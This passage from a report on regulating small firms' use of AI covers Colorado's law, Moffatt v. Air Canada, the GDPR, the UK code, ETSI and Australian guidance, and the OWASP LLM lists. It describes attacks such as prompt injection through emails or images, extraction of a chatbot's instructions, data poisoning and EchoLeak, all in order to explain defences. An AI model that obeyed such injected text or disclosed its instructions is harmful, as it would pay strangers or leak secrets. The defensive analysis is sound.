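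The signed text does not exempt small employers or small deployers. Colorado has dropped the 2024 act's relief for some deployers with fewer than 50 employees and now bases the duties on use instead of headcount. The law makes exceptions for certain sectors, including many health care organizations subject to federal privacy rules, but not for their employment decisions.

A deployer must post a clear notice before it uses the technology in such a decision. A prominent link near the application form is enough. If the decision goes against the person, the deployer has 30 days to explain in plain language what it decided and what role the technology played. It must also describe the person's rights and offer a simple way to request more information, such as the product's name and the kinds of personal data it used.

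The person can then ask for instructions on correcting wrong personal data, and for *meaningful human review*. The reviewer must have training and the authority to change the decision, must look at the available primary evidence, and must not simply accept the system's output. The deployer has to offer this review only "to the extent commercially reasonable". Depending on how the attorney general interprets that phrase, it could excuse a small firm from much of this duty or very little of it. The deployer must also keep records of its compliance for at least three years after each decision.

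Vendors must help with much of this by describing a product's limits, explaining how to use and review it, and announcing important updates. But they owe this help only to deployers using a product they sold or configured for consequential decisions. A firm that uses a general-purpose chatbot to rank people has no right to it, and in a discrimination case the firm can't pass the blame to a vendor that never intended that use.

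Only the attorney general can enforce these duties, so a person who never received an explanation can't sue under this law. Until 2030, the attorney general must usually give a deployer 60 days to correct a violation before taking action, unless the violation was knowing or repeated. The legislature set aside $46,190 for the first year and assumed enforcement would need an extra 0.4 of a full-time position. A small firm that makes an honest mistake and fixes it quickly is unlikely to pay a penalty, though other laws against discrimination still apply in full.

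### The chatbot that promised a refund

In most cases, a customer harmed by a small firm's chatbot will have to rely on much older law, because the harm will involve neither a banned practice nor a consequential decision. The best-known example is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims case decided by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal.

On 11 November 2022, the day his grandmother died in Ontario, Jake Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to find a flight from Vancouver to Toronto and asked its chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. The chatbot replied that someone who had already travelled could claim the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The reply linked to a page with the opposite rule, that the airline accepted no claims after the journey.

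Moffatt relied on the chatbot and booked a flight out for C$794.98, then booked a flight back five days later for C$845.38. An employee had estimated on the phone that the reduced fare would be about C$380 each way. Moffatt applied for a refund of the difference on 17 November and exchanged emails with the airline for months. When Moffatt sent a screenshot of the chatbot's answer in February 2023, an employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but they couldn't agree on a refund.

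Tribunal member Christopher Rivers treated the claim as negligent misrepresentation. Moffatt had to show that the airline owed a duty of care and carelessly gave wrong or misleading information, and that Moffatt reasonably relied on that information and lost money as a result. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Rivers called this "a remarkable submission". He held the company responsible for all the information on its website, which included the chatbot, and saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of the site against another.

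Rivers ordered Air Canada to pay Moffatt C$812.02: C$650.88 in damages, C$36.14 in interest and C$125 in tribunal fees.

The decision is weak precedent. The tribunal is not a court, as Business Law Today notes, and other judges don't have to follow it. A few days after the decision, in a message to fellow academics headed *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, the law professor Steve Hedley called it "a low-level decision" with a rather superficial analysis. Air Canada also defended itself badly. It did not explain how its chatbot worked, and it relied on contract terms without producing them, so the tribunal never had to decide whether a good disclaimer would have protected the airline.

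Courts elsewhere are still likely to accept this reasoning, because it applies ordinary rules about careless statements and needs no new theory of AI. Rivers asked whether the airline had taken reasonable care, so a firm that had tested its chatbot and corrected known errors would have a better defence than one that had left it unchecked. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce takes a similar view in its statement on English law.

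### Personal data and misleading practices

Data protection law applies to many uses that the AI Act barely regulates. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the property manager needs a legal ground for giving tenants' data to a model. It may use only the data it needs, and it must have a contract requiring the vendor to follow its instructions when processing the data. If an employee uploads a spreadsheet of tenants to an unapproved chatbot, the firm may have to notify the data protection authority within 72 hours, unless the leak is unlikely to put anyone at risk.

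The GDPR also restricts decisions that a system makes alone and that seriously affect a person. Such a decision needs a specific justification, and in most cases the person can ask for a human to review it. The Commission has proposed changes to the GDPR as well, but White & Case reported after the July amendment that these were still under negotiation. The United States has no equivalent federal law for private firms in general. State privacy laws fill part of the gap, but many exempt businesses that hold data on few people.

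Laws against unfair commercial practices cover what a firm tells consumers, whether a person or a language model writes it. In the EU, a trader may not mislead consumers in a way that affects their choices, and US federal and state laws prohibit deceptive practices in similar terms. If the chatbot regularly tells tenants they must pay for repairs that are the owner's responsibility, a consumer authority could act without waiting for a tenant to sue.

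### The same firm under both laws

The property manager's present uses attract few specific duties in either place, but sorting people attracts many more.

| Use | EU AI Act | Colorado from 1 January 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Staff assistant for letters and summaries | Staff literacy | Outside the law if it only drafts or organizes information for a person to review |
| Customer chatbot | Staff literacy; the provider discloses that it is an AI and marks its text | Outside the law on two conditions |
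| Agent for repairs and small refunds | Same as for the chatbot | Probably outside, as routine or low-stakes |
| Ranking job applicants | High-risk; duties from 2 December 2027 | Covered |
| Ranking rental applicants | Not listed as such; high-risk if it assesses creditworthiness | Covered |

Colorado sets two conditions for the chatbot that are easy to overlook. It must not be sold, configured or intended for consequential decisions, and an acceptable use policy must prohibit using its output for them. If the vendor's terms don't already prohibit this, the property manager can meet the second condition by adding one sentence to its staff rules.

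Suppose the firm gets 40 applications for a flat. A model scores them on income, references and rental history, and the office manager opens only the ten with the highest scores and chooses a tenant from those.

In Colorado, the firm owes all the duties. It must put a notice next to the application form and, within 30 days of the decision, send explanations to the 39 people it turned down. If one of them asks for a review, a trained person with the authority to change the result must look at the application itself. By then someone else may be living in the flat. The statute doesn't require the firm to offer the next vacant one, though it could, so the right to a review may help the applicant little unless the firm handles these requests before it signs a lease.

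In the EU, the same ranking might not be high-risk. Annex III's entries on essential services cover matters such as public benefits, credit and certain kinds of insurance, and none mentions private renting. A tool that only checks whether applicants want to move in on the right date would fall outside these entries, but one that evaluates whether they can pay their debts probably falls under the entry on creditworthiness. The Act's preamble gives access to housing as one reason for that entry. The firm's scores for income and rental history come close to such an evaluation, so the firm should assume that the high-risk duties will apply from December 2027. A public housing office that uses AI to decide who qualifies for assistance is more clearly covered.

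Until then, the rejected applicants in the EU can rely mainly on the GDPR. The office manager never opened 30 of the applications, so the model in effect made those decisions. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that even a credit score can count as an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it, so the 30 applicants could probably ask for human review. Discrimination law also applies, whether or not a model did the ranking. EU law bans racial discrimination in housing, and the American Fair Housing Act covers race and several other characteristics. In 2024 SafeRent, an American company that scores rental applicants, agreed to pay about $2.3 million to settle a discrimination suit.

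### What the statutes leave uncovered

The gaps are widest for the ways small organizations use language models. A tenant who reads the Article 50 notice knows that a machine is answering, but the notice does not ensure that the answer is correct. The AI Act requires accuracy and cybersecurity only for high-risk systems. Neither the Act nor Colorado's law requires the property manager to cap the agent's refunds, test the chatbot on questions about gas leaks, or have someone in the office who can switch the system off.

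The GDPR partly fills one gap by requiring appropriate security for personal data. A firm whose agent sends tenants' bank details to an attacker after a prompt injection may well have broken that rule. But the regulation doesn't specify which measures are appropriate for an agent. If the attacker takes only money, the GDPR may not apply, and the owner must again ask what a court would later consider reasonable.

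Congress is unlikely to close these gaps soon. The three main federal proposals of late 2026, the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act, all target the companies that develop the most advanced models. None had become law by 4 December, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), and none would override stronger state laws. The SAFE AI Act could still matter to small deployers, because it would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. A tenant who lost money through the agent's mistake might then have a claim against the model's developer, but the proposal is still a discussion draft.

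## Government codes of practice and guides for small firms

Several governments have published voluntary advice on matters the statutes leave open, such as what an agent should be able to access and who can switch it off. No regulator will fine the owner of the property management company for ignoring this advice, but a court might treat it as evidence of what a careful firm would have done. The owner needs practical instructions anyway.

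### Who does what under the UK code

DSIT's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) is the most detailed of these documents. It has 13 principles, ranging from staff training to the disposal of old data, which are divided into 72 numbered provisions. DSIT uses "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations. The code is voluntary, so the requirements matter only to organizations that want to claim they follow it.

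Most provisions name one or more roles. A *Developer* creates or adapts a model or system, a *System Operator* deploys one in its own infrastructure, and *End-users* are the employees and consumers who use it. The property manager buys finished products, so it is a System Operator for its staff assistant, chatbot and agent. It is probably also a *Data Custodian*, because it decides which documents the chatbot can search. Its employees and tenants are End-users.

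A firm that pays a freelancer to build its chatbot probably becomes a Developer too, much as it would become a provider under the AI Act. It would then need, for example, an audit trail for its prompts and datasets.

### The 32 requirements for a System Operator

Of the 72 provisions, 32 contain a "shall" that names System Operators. Another five don't name this role but could apply to it: four concern staff training, and one requires reassessing the risks whenever someone changes a setting. The table sorts the 32 by how difficult they would be for the property manager. The sorting is a matter of judgement, and a firm with a good IT contractor could move several provisions from the second row to the first.

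| Difficulty for a firm of 12 | Number | Requirements, with provision numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14 | Write down what the system is for and its risks (2.1); give it only the permissions it needs (2.6); pass on known threats to users (3.2); list AI tools and their connections (5.1); protect sensitive data (5.4); publish a way to report security flaws (6.4); justify the use of any poorly documented model and share the reasons (7.2, 7.2.2); tell users about data use, proper use, limits and security updates (10.1, 10.2, 10.2.1, 10.2.2); keep logs (12.1); delete data when retiring a system (13.2) |
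| Hard | 11 | Assess outside components and suppliers (2.4, 2.7); analyse threats and choose controls (3.1, 3.1.3); support human oversight with technical measures (4.3); track versions of AI assets (5.2); adapt the disaster recovery plan (5.3); review access controls (6.1); write and test incident and recovery plans (6.5); add safeguards for poorly documented models (7.2.1); test before launch with the developer's support (9.2) |
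| Out of reach or ill-fitting | 7 | Ensure that the system withstands attacks (2.2); clean data and inputs when designing the model (5.4.1); secure the supply chain for developing it (7.1); re-run evaluations on the model (7.3); announce model updates in advance (7.4); deliver patches to users (11.1); dispose safely of a model or training data on transfer (13.1) |

The list of tools is a good place to start. The office manager writes down the three products, who has an account, and which documents and systems each one can reach. She can then use the list to meet a more valuable requirement, which is to give each system only the permissions it needs. The agent has to read repair requests and make bookings, but it doesn't need to delete messages or open the folder with the flat owners' bank statements. If the product doesn't let her remove those permissions, she can set up a separate mailbox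 for repairs and connect the agent only to that.

*Threat modelling* is harder. It means working out who might attack a system, how, and what they could gain. DSIT recommends covering attacks such as data poisoning, in which someone plants harmful examples in a model's training data, but the property manager had no part in training the model and can't inspect the data. A more useful exercise, which would take about an hour, would be for the owner and the office manager to list everyone who can write text that the agent might read, and then everything the agent could do in response.

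A tested recovery plan takes longer. Someone has to write down how the firm would book repairs without the agent and restore a calendar the agent had wiped. The staff then have to spend a morning trying the plan. Only about a fifth of the smallest British firms have a formal plan for any kind of security incident, so few are likely to write and test one for AI.

Other requirements make little sense for a small customer. Evaluating a laboratory's model properly can take thousands of test questions and people who can interpret the results. The office manager could usefully ask the chatbot 20 typical tenant questions again after each update, but this would not amount to re-running the vendor's evaluations.

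The property manager can announce a model update in advance, as the code requires, only if it knows the update is coming. Developers must notify System Operators of security updates, but DSIT only recommends that they help customers prepare for other changes to a model, for example with a preview. A vendor could therefore meet every requirement in the code and still leave the property manager unable to give tenants advance notice.

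The code only recommends some useful measures. The firm must keep logs, but analysing them is optional, though recommended. If the agent issued 200 improper refunds over a weekend, the firm could meet the logging requirement without anyone noticing. The code also recommends, but does not require, that the firm be able to restore a system to a known good state.

Independent security testing is also recommended rather than required, which suits small firms because it can be expensive. For DSIT's *Mapping of the AI and software security services market* (2026), researchers asked AI security companies what their most popular services cost a customer on average. Of the 236 services the companies described, 37% cost £50,000 or more a year and 35% were free. Prices usually rise with the customer's size, so a firm of 12 might pay less than the average for a £50,000 service, but it would still have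 trouble budgeting for it.

### When cost is an excuse

Provision 3.1.3 is the code's main concession to limited budgets. DSIT requires System Operators to apply controls to the risks they have identified, but lets them consider the price of a control, within their "corporate risk tolerance". The property manager may therefore accept some risks that would cost too much to reduce.

This is sensible, but the provision is wrong to measure cost against a firm's risk tolerance. That is the amount of risk the firm is willing to accept, and much of the risk from the agent falls on tenants and flat owners. The firm's owner could comply with 3.1.3 and still turn down the $600 control from the earlier example because it saves her own firm only $300 a year, even though she would owe it to her tenants under Hand's formula.

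The concession is also limited to the controls that a firm chooses after analysing its threats, so the firm has to do the analysis first. Read literally, it doesn't excuse anyone from the other requirements, such as the tested recovery plan. An owner who can't meet every requirement would do better to say which ones she meets than to claim that she follows the whole code.

### From British code to European standard

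The British government planned from the start to turn DSIT's *AI Cyber Security Code of Practice* (2025) into an international standard. In its introduction to the code, it promised to submit the text to ETSI, the European Telecommunications Standards Institute, and then update the British version to match the finished standard.

ETSI published a technical specification, TS 104 223, in April 2025. Infosecurity Magazine's *ETSI Unveils New Baseline Requirements for Securing AI* reported that the specification had 13 principles and 72 provisions, the same numbers as the British code. In December, ETSI turned it into a full European Standard, EN 304 223, *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025). Countries had until 30 September 2026 to publish or endorse it as a national standard and withdraw any conflicting national standards.

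ETSI's version repeats the British code's provisions almost word for word, and one definition still refers to "the voluntary Code". ETSI added notes that link the roles to the EU AI Act, explaining that a System Operator can be a deployer and can also become a provider by changing the system. It dropped a table that helps organizations work out which role they have, so a small firm may find the British code easier to use.

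The European Standard is also voluntary. EVS, the Estonian standards body, lists no associated EU directive or regulation in its entry for the standard, *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025). Following the standard may help a firm show that it was careful, but it doesn't prove compliance with the AI Act.

The UK does not appear to have updated its own code yet. In January 2026 the trade association techUK expected an update soon (*ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security*), and in July DSIT still wrote that the code "will shortly be updated". The government moved the cyber security team to another department that month (DSIT, *DCMS cyber security newsletter*, 2026), which may have delayed the update. The delay makes little practical difference, because a firm that follows the 2025 code already meets nearly everything in the European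 standard.

### What the implementation guide offers

Many respondents to the government's consultation on the code wanted help implementing it. DSIT commissioned John Sotiropoulos, a security architect at the software company Kainos, to write a companion guide. DSIT's *Government response on cyber security for AI* describes the guide as support for "particularly small and medium enterprises".

Sotiropoulos's *Implementation Guide for the AI Cyber Security Code of Practice* explains the provisions through four use cases: a chatbot built on a bought model, a fraud detection system, a company that sells access to its own large model, and a small organization that develops an openly available one. The chatbot case is closest to the property manager's, and its examples include a small retailer whose chatbot answers questions about orders.

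The guide makes some requirements much lighter for small organizations. A large company should review its AI security training at least once a year, while a small one can keep a note of important developments, such as a new edition of the OWASP list of security risks, and discuss them with staff. Sotiropoulos also advises checking whether a chatbot needs a language model at all, since a simpler program may be enough for a simple task. If the property manager's tenants mostly ask for opening hours and a repair form, a web page with both would remove most of the risk.

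Other advice in the guide suits a bigger organization. For the chatbot case, it recommends separate training for engineers, risk officers and the chief information security officer, none of whom the property manager employs. All four cases also involve an organization that develops something, while many small firms only subscribe to a finished product. None of the cases involves an agent that reads strangers' email and pays out money.

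*Secure AI Adoption* (2026), which Ireland's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC-IE) wrote for the public sector, comes closer to ordinary office use. It works through the examples of a browser-based assistant for documents and a public chatbot for a citizen information service.

### Three guides for small organizations

Governments and researchers have also written guides for organizations with few resources. The three below cover much more than security and differ most in what they put first.

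Canada's industry department (ISED) published the first, *Toolkit for small- and medium-sized enterprises (SMEs) deploying artificial intelligence (AI)*, on behalf of the G7 countries. It draws on a 2025 workshop and survey with more than 260 participants from 26 countries. They discussed the G7's 11 principles for organizations that develop advanced AI, and the toolkit focuses on the three that small firms found hardest to apply.

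The first of these is to identify risks before using a system. For riskier uses, ISED suggests buying from a trusted supplier that has already tested its product. The second is to watch for errors and misuse after launch. If a customer service chatbot keeps giving wrong information, the firm may need the developer's help to fix it. The third concerns technical standards. ISED gives good advice in telling small firms to favour vendors whose products meet them. It also wants these firms to look for chances to help write standards, but a firm with 12 employees can safely leave that to others.

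Most of the remaining text describes more than a dozen outside resources, including Canada's list of pre-qualified AI suppliers, a database of AI incidents, and a Council of Europe method for assessing effects on human rights and democracy. An owner could spend a week reading them before making any changes. The toolkit is also part of a wider effort to get small firms to use more AI. According to the G7's *Statement on the SME AI Adoption Blueprint* (2025), ministers met in Montréal that December to explore ways to "accelerate" such use. That may help explain why the toolkit offers many resources but sets few strict requirements.

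CSET starts with whether an organization should adopt AI at all. Its five steps are to assess readiness, write rules for employees' own use of AI, choose a suitable task, limit the system's scope, and decide what to protect first. It considers a decision to wait good management, partly because early research suggests that small firms can gain by letting others adopt AI first.

The rules for employees come second because delaying them won't stop employees from using AI. In a 2024 survey by Microsoft and LinkedIn that CSET cites, 80% of the AI users in small and medium-sized firms had brought their own tools. Microsoft sells AI products and the figure is old, but the more recent US census research also found workers using AI in firms that had not formally adopted it.

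For protection, CSET prioritizes data, infrastructure and testing. The owner should read the vendor's terms to learn what happens to tenants' data, and keep the AI system separate from the firm's other systems. She should also start with a pilot and extend it in stages, for instance by having the agent draft refunds for a month before it issues any. An existing manager can take responsibility for all of this, as long as everyone knows who it is.

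In October 2025, Australia's National Artificial Intelligence Centre's *Guidance for AI adoption* (2025) condensed ten earlier "guardrails" into six practices, beginning with "Decide who is accountable". The Australian Government's *Guidance for AI Adoption* (2025) recommends this shorter version for small and medium-sized businesses and charities. It divides 30 actions into 13 for getting started and 17 for later, which makes it the easiest of the three to follow.

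The first 13 actions include naming a senior person responsible for AI, writing a policy, keeping a register of AI systems, and telling people when they are dealing with one. The National Artificial Intelligence Centre links to templates for the policy and the register. A firm should ask the supplier for proof of testing, run its own tests, give people a way to challenge the system's decisions, and make sure a person can pause the system or shut it down.

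The guidance also explains why the same product can need different controls in different settings. A chatbot that answers simple questions during business hours, when an employee can monitor it, is low-risk. The risk grows if it runs at all hours and takes harder questions, such as when a tenant reports a gas smell to the property manager's chatbot at midnight.

The division into early and later actions is sometimes odd. Screening for risky uses is among the first 13 actions, but applying controls in proportion to the risk is among the 17 later ones, so the property manager could complete the first stage, identify its agent as risky and still have no refund cap.

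| Step | DSIT code | ISED toolkit | CSET | National Artificial Intelligence Centre |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What comes first | Staff awareness of threats | Risks before use | Whether to adopt AI | Who is accountable |
| Assess risks before use | Required | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Check the vendor or product | Required | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Train staff or give them rules | Required | No | Yes | Yes |
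| Run the firm's own tests | Required | No | Yes | Yes |
| Limit the system's access | Required | No | Yes | Not directly |
| Give people a way to challenge decisions | No | No | No | Yes |
| Be able to shut the system down | Not directly | No | Not directly | Yes |

All four documents recommend assessing risks before using a system and checking the vendor or its product. Both steps are worth taking, but neither stops a harmful action once the system is running. A limit on what the agent can do still works if the risk assessment was wrong and the vendor's tests missed something. Only DSIT and CSET recommend such limits directly, and neither mentions a cap on payments.

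### Wrong answers, unfair decisions and vague advice

The UK code covers security, so a firm can follow it and still harm people even when nobody attacks its system. Suppose a tenant asks the firm's chatbot how much notice she must give, and it answers one month when her lease requires two. She moves out and owes an extra month's rent. The firm had limited the chatbot's permissions, kept its logs and warned users that it makes mistakes, so it could have met every requirement within its reach. The nearest provision recommends analysing logs to ensure that models "continue to produce desired outputs". An employee might find the wrong answer that way, but probably only after the tenant had left.

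An unfair decision can pass in the same way. A secure system may still give low scores to rental applicants who have recently arrived from abroad, because they have no local references. Australia's guidance would help more here. It recommends considering in advance who might be harmed, especially vulnerable groups, and letting them challenge the result.

DSIT could have defined security more broadly. In a guide for small businesses, which NCSC New Zealand's *Joint Guidance* introduces, Australian and New Zealand agencies list unreliable model answers among the main cyber security risks. Sotiropoulos also advises chatbot operators to assess the legal and reputational risks of misleading answers, although this goes beyond the wording of the code.

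The broader guides have the opposite weakness, because much of their advice is hard to check. The National Artificial Intelligence Centre asks for human oversight that matches each system's autonomy and the stakes. One assessor might accept a weekly review of the agent's refunds, while another might expect a person to approve each refund. The guides also set no numbers, such as how many questions to test or how quickly someone must be able to stop an agent.

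Checking whether an organization follows the UK code isn't simple either. Sotiropoulos deliberately left out how to verify each provision, since standards bodies have a separate process for that. ETSI's assessment method, TS 104 216, was still in development in January 2026, according to techUK. DSIT published the AI code without a certificate comparable to Britain's Cyber Essentials, a checkable scheme that small firms do take part in. Cyber Essentials is open to businesses of any size and awarded 61,430 certificates in the year to June 2026.

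More specific wording would solve part of the problem. Australia's advice to build in "human override points" is vague, but a more specific version could be tested. An assessor could visit the property manager when the office manager is away, ask another employee to switch off the agent, and time how long it takes.

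## Security lists from OWASP and the Center for Internet Security

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a nonprofit foundation, publishes free guidance on software security, including a list of security risks for large language model (LLM) applications. In his guide to the British code, Sotiropoulos suggests that small organizations discuss each new edition of the list with their staff. The latest edition, the *Top 10 for LLM Applications 2026*, came out on 3 August (OWASP, 2026). Hundreds of security experts contributed to it. It has 122 pages, up from 46, according to Citadelo's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026).

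### The ten risks

Respan's *OWASP LLM Top 10* (2026), from a company that sells tests of AI systems, explains each entry in detail. Here are the ten in OWASP's order, with examples from the property manager:

1. *Prompt injection.* A stranger's email tells the agent to send a refund to a new bank account. The new edition also covers instructions hidden in images and audio, so a photograph of a leaking tap could carry the attack.
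2. *Sensitive information disclosure.* The chatbot tells one tenant about another's unpaid rent. Data can also leak through logs or through the requests that a model sends to its tools.
3. *Excessive agency.* The agent only needs to read repair requests and book plumbers, but it can also delete the whole mailbox. Any wrong output can then do far more damage.
4. *Supply chain.* The chatbot's vendor builds its product on a model or add-on that someone has tampered with.
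5. *Data and model poisoning.* Someone slips a false repairs policy into the documents that the chatbot searches. The entry covers this as well as poisoned training data.
6. *Unbounded consumption.* A prankster sends the chatbot thousands of long questions overnight, and the firm gets the bill.
7. *Misinformation.* The agent misreads an email, concludes that a flat's owner has approved a new boiler, and orders one.
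8. *Hidden context exposure.* A visitor persuades the chatbot to reveal its instructions, in which the office manager had written the code for the key safe.
9. *Vector and embedding weaknesses.* Many retrieval systems store each passage as an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and look for passages with similar numbers. If the vendor keeps several customers' documents in one store, a search could return another firm's leases.
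10. *Improper output handling.* Other software uses the model's output without checking it. EchoLeak worked partly because the employee's browser loaded an image from an address that the model had generated.

Only the first two risks kept their places from the 2025 edition. Excessive agency rose from sixth to third and unbounded consumption from tenth to sixth, while improper output handling fell from fifth to last. Security companies often refer to the risks by number, and as Respan points out, LLM06 meant excessive agency in 2025 but now means unbounded consumption. If a vendor tells the office manager that it has tested its product for LLM06, she should ask which edition it used.

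### How OWASP ranked them

OWASP ranked the risks in earlier editions of its list by a vote among practitioners. For the 2026 edition, it also collected 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of AI harms. Steve Wilson, who founded the project, told ReversingLabs that the team built classifiers, programs that read each record and sorted it by type of risk. The classifiers sorted 6,639 of the records, and the other 1,075 (14%) lacked enough detail.

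The vote counts for three-quarters of the final ranking and the incidents for one-quarter, because the project's leaders didn't want a single year of imperfect data to overturn the judgement of hundreds of practitioners.

The vote and the incident record differed most on two risks. According to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), prompt injection ranked first in the vote but would have dropped out of the top ten on incident counts alone. Misinformation ranked near the bottom of the vote but near the top of the incident record, and it placed seventh on the final list.

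Invented ranks show how much the weights matter. If misinformation ranked ninth in the vote and second in the incident data, its weighted average would be 0.75 × 9 + 0.25 × 2 = 7.25, close to its actual place. Equal weights would give 5.5. OWASP probably used a finer measure than ranks, such as each risk's share of the vote. If it had averaged ranks, prompt injection would have scored at least 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 11 = 3.5, and sensitive information disclosure, whose ranks in the vote and the incident data agreed, would most likely have placed above it.

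The voters may have underrated misinformation because of their jobs. Security specialists spend their days on attacks, and many work for companies that sell defences against them. But a chatbot can give a tenant the wrong notice period without being attacked. For a firm with no one checking the chatbot's answers, the incident record is probably a better guide than the vote, and misinformation belongs well above seventh place.

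### Do good defences explain the low count?

OWASP says few successful prompt injections reach a public database because security teams work so hard to stop them. The project's leaders call this a "defense effect". As a result, "the public count understates the risk", according to the OWASP document quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*.

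This is plausible for large vendors such as Microsoft, which fixed EchoLeak before any known harm. But Wilson also told ReversingLabs that attackers are improving their techniques faster than models are getting better at detecting them. If he is right, better detection can't explain the low count, though limits on what a model can do after an attack might.

The count could be low because attacks are rare, because victims don't notice them, or because the classifiers filed them under another heading. The last is a real possibility, since one incident can fit several entries. EchoLeak, for example, began with a prompt injection, disclosed sensitive information and relied on careless handling of the output. OWASP's separate *Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (2025) gives it as an example of another risk, "Agent Goal Hijack".

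Counts by other groups differ widely. In 2025 the security company Adversa AI attributed 35% of real-world AI security incidents to simple prompts. Adversa sells AI security, so it has an interest in a high figure, but that alone can't explain the gap between a third of all incidents and a place outside the top ten. Most of the difference probably comes from how each group collected and sorted its incidents.

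OWASP could test this explanation by comparing incidents at large, well-protected companies with those at small ones. If defences keep the count down, injections should succeed more often where defences are weak. However, the data probably include few incidents at small firms, because public databases often miss them.

A vulnerability database lists flaws in named software products so that users know what to fix. If the office manager gives the agent permission to delete the mailbox and it does so, the product has no flaw to list. If the agent paid a stranger, she would call the bank and then the vendor, and would not think to report it to a database. A database of AI harms depends mostly on news stories and other public reports, so it is likely to include Air Canada's chatbot but not a tenant who quietly paid an extra month's rent.

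Collections of this kind can also contain entries in which nobody was harmed. *GenAI & Agentic AI Security Incidents*, a public dataset with no stated link to OWASP's, counts newly disclosed flaws and researchers' demonstrations as incidents alongside real attacks. It also has an entry for each test that one popular scanning tool runs.

For the same reasons, the owner can't use the 7,714 incidents to estimate P in Hand's formula. She would need to know how many organizations were running similar agents and how many of their failures went unrecorded, and nobody has either number. She can still set a refund cap without settling the dispute, because the cap limits the loss whatever the cause.

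### A list of risks is not a list of duties

OWASP's main advice is to "stop trying to build a model that cannot be fooled" and to build the surrounding system so that nothing important breaks when somebody fools the model. This advice suits small deployers, who can change only the surrounding system. Dave Hayes of the software company FusionAuth similarly told ReversingLabs that no one can guarantee a model won't be fooled, but that permissions work the same way every time.

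Larry Maccherone, the founder of the software company Lumenize, disagrees with part of this. He expects security teams to respond by adding gates and approval steps, even though an agent generates its behaviour afresh each time, so nobody can approve it in advance. He would rather give AI systems enough freedom to find and fix their own faults, with better feedback when something goes wrong. That may suit a software company with engineers to supervise the repairs, but the property manager has no engineers, and a refund cap doesn't require anyone to predict what the agent will do. Maccherone is right about feedback, though, because if the agent hits its daily limit every night for a week and nobody checks, the firm loses seven times the limit.

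The owner still can't tell from the advice what she has to do. For example, OWASP recommends spending caps to limit unbounded consumption, but it doesn't specify who should set the cap, how high it should be, or what would prove that it exists. The vendor, the freelancer who built the chatbot, or the office manager could set it, and it could be $50 a month or $5,000.

A duty would need all of these. For example, a duty could require the office manager to set a $100 monthly limit on the chatbot's account and keep a dated screenshot of the setting. An assessor could then check in a minute whether she had done it.

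OWASP wrote the list for developers, software architects and security teams, and did not mean it as a set of duties. It describes its publications as guidance, as Respan notes, but auditors and large buyers treat them as a baseline. A customer learns very little from a vendor's statement that it "follows the OWASP Top 10", because nobody has defined what following it would involve.

The office manager can reduce most of the ten risks by removing permissions, capping spending, keeping secrets out of the chatbot's instructions and choosing which documents it searches. She can do almost nothing about a tampered model, a shared store of embeddings or the way a product handles the model's output. For those she needs evidence from the vendor, and a list of ten headings doesn't specify what to ask for.

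### A standard with 191 requirements

A second OWASP document, the *Artificial Intelligence Security Verification Standard* (AISVS), is much closer to a list of duties. Version 1.0 contains 191 requirements in 12 chapters, ranging from the integrity of training data to the monitoring of a running system. OWASP intends each requirement to be testable. An accompanying wiki explains which attack each requirement counters, how to check it and how mature the available tools are.

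Requirement C9.4.3, in the chapter on agents, reads: "Verify that agent identity credentials rotate on a defined schedule." The property manager's agent logs in to the mailbox with a credential, which is in effect a password for software. Rotating it means replacing it regularly so that a stolen copy stops working. An assessor can ask for the schedule and check when somebody last changed the credential.

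This requirement is far easier to check than advice to limit excessive agency, but it has two gaps. It sets no interval, so a firm could replace the credential every ten years and still have a defined schedule. It also doesn't specify who must act. If the firm subscribes to a ready-made agent, the vendor may hold the credential, and the office manager may not know it exists.

The same chapter covers several measures that matter to the property manager. LRQA's *OWASP AISVS 1.0* mentions limits on how much an agent may do in one run, human approval for high-impact actions, and a kill switch that stops the agent at once. A payment to a new bank account would be an obvious action to require approval for.

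Each requirement belongs to one of three levels:

| Level | What it contains | When OWASP says to use it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Essential controls for every AI system | All uses, including internal tools and low-risk systems |
| 2 | Standard controls for sensitive data or important decisions | Live systems, customer-facing AI, personal data |
| 3 | Advanced controls against sophisticated attacks | Critical infrastructure, safety-critical AI, high-value targets, regulated industries |

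Level 1, which OWASP calls the "essential baseline", would not be enough for any of the property manager's three systems. The chatbot is customer-facing, and the agent handles tenants' names and addresses, as does the staff assistant whenever an employee uses it to draft a letter. OWASP recommends Level 2 for systems like these, and it advises most live systems to aim at least that high.

There is no contradiction, because a control that everyone needs may still not be enough on its own. But the word "baseline" could mislead a buyer. A vendor could advertise a customer chatbot as meeting Level 1, which is less than OWASP recommends for that product, and an owner who saw the word "essential" might well think it was enough.

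The categories are also too broad for small organizations. A dentist with four employees works in a regulated industry, so under a literal reading her letter-drafting assistant would belong in Level 3, along with the control systems of a power station. OWASP tells organizations to choose a level according to their own risks, so the dentist could choose a lower one, but she would need to know enough about security to defend that choice.

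Many of the requirements also suit people who build AI products better than people who buy them. *The First Real Standard for AI Security* (2026), a blog post from April that may describe a draft, recommends starting with four Level 1 items: screening inputs for prompt injection, deciding which instructions take priority, defining exactly what kinds of input the system accepts, and treating text taken from images as untrusted. A developer could build all four into a product, but the office manager could at most find out whether the vendor had done so.

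She would also struggle to get through the standard. At 15 minutes each, 191 requirements would take her about 48 hours, more than a working week, before she changed any settings. The standard makes more sense as a source of questions for vendors, one of the uses OWASP suggests. She should ask for the version as well as the level, because the numbering can change between versions.

### The CIS Controls and their smallest group

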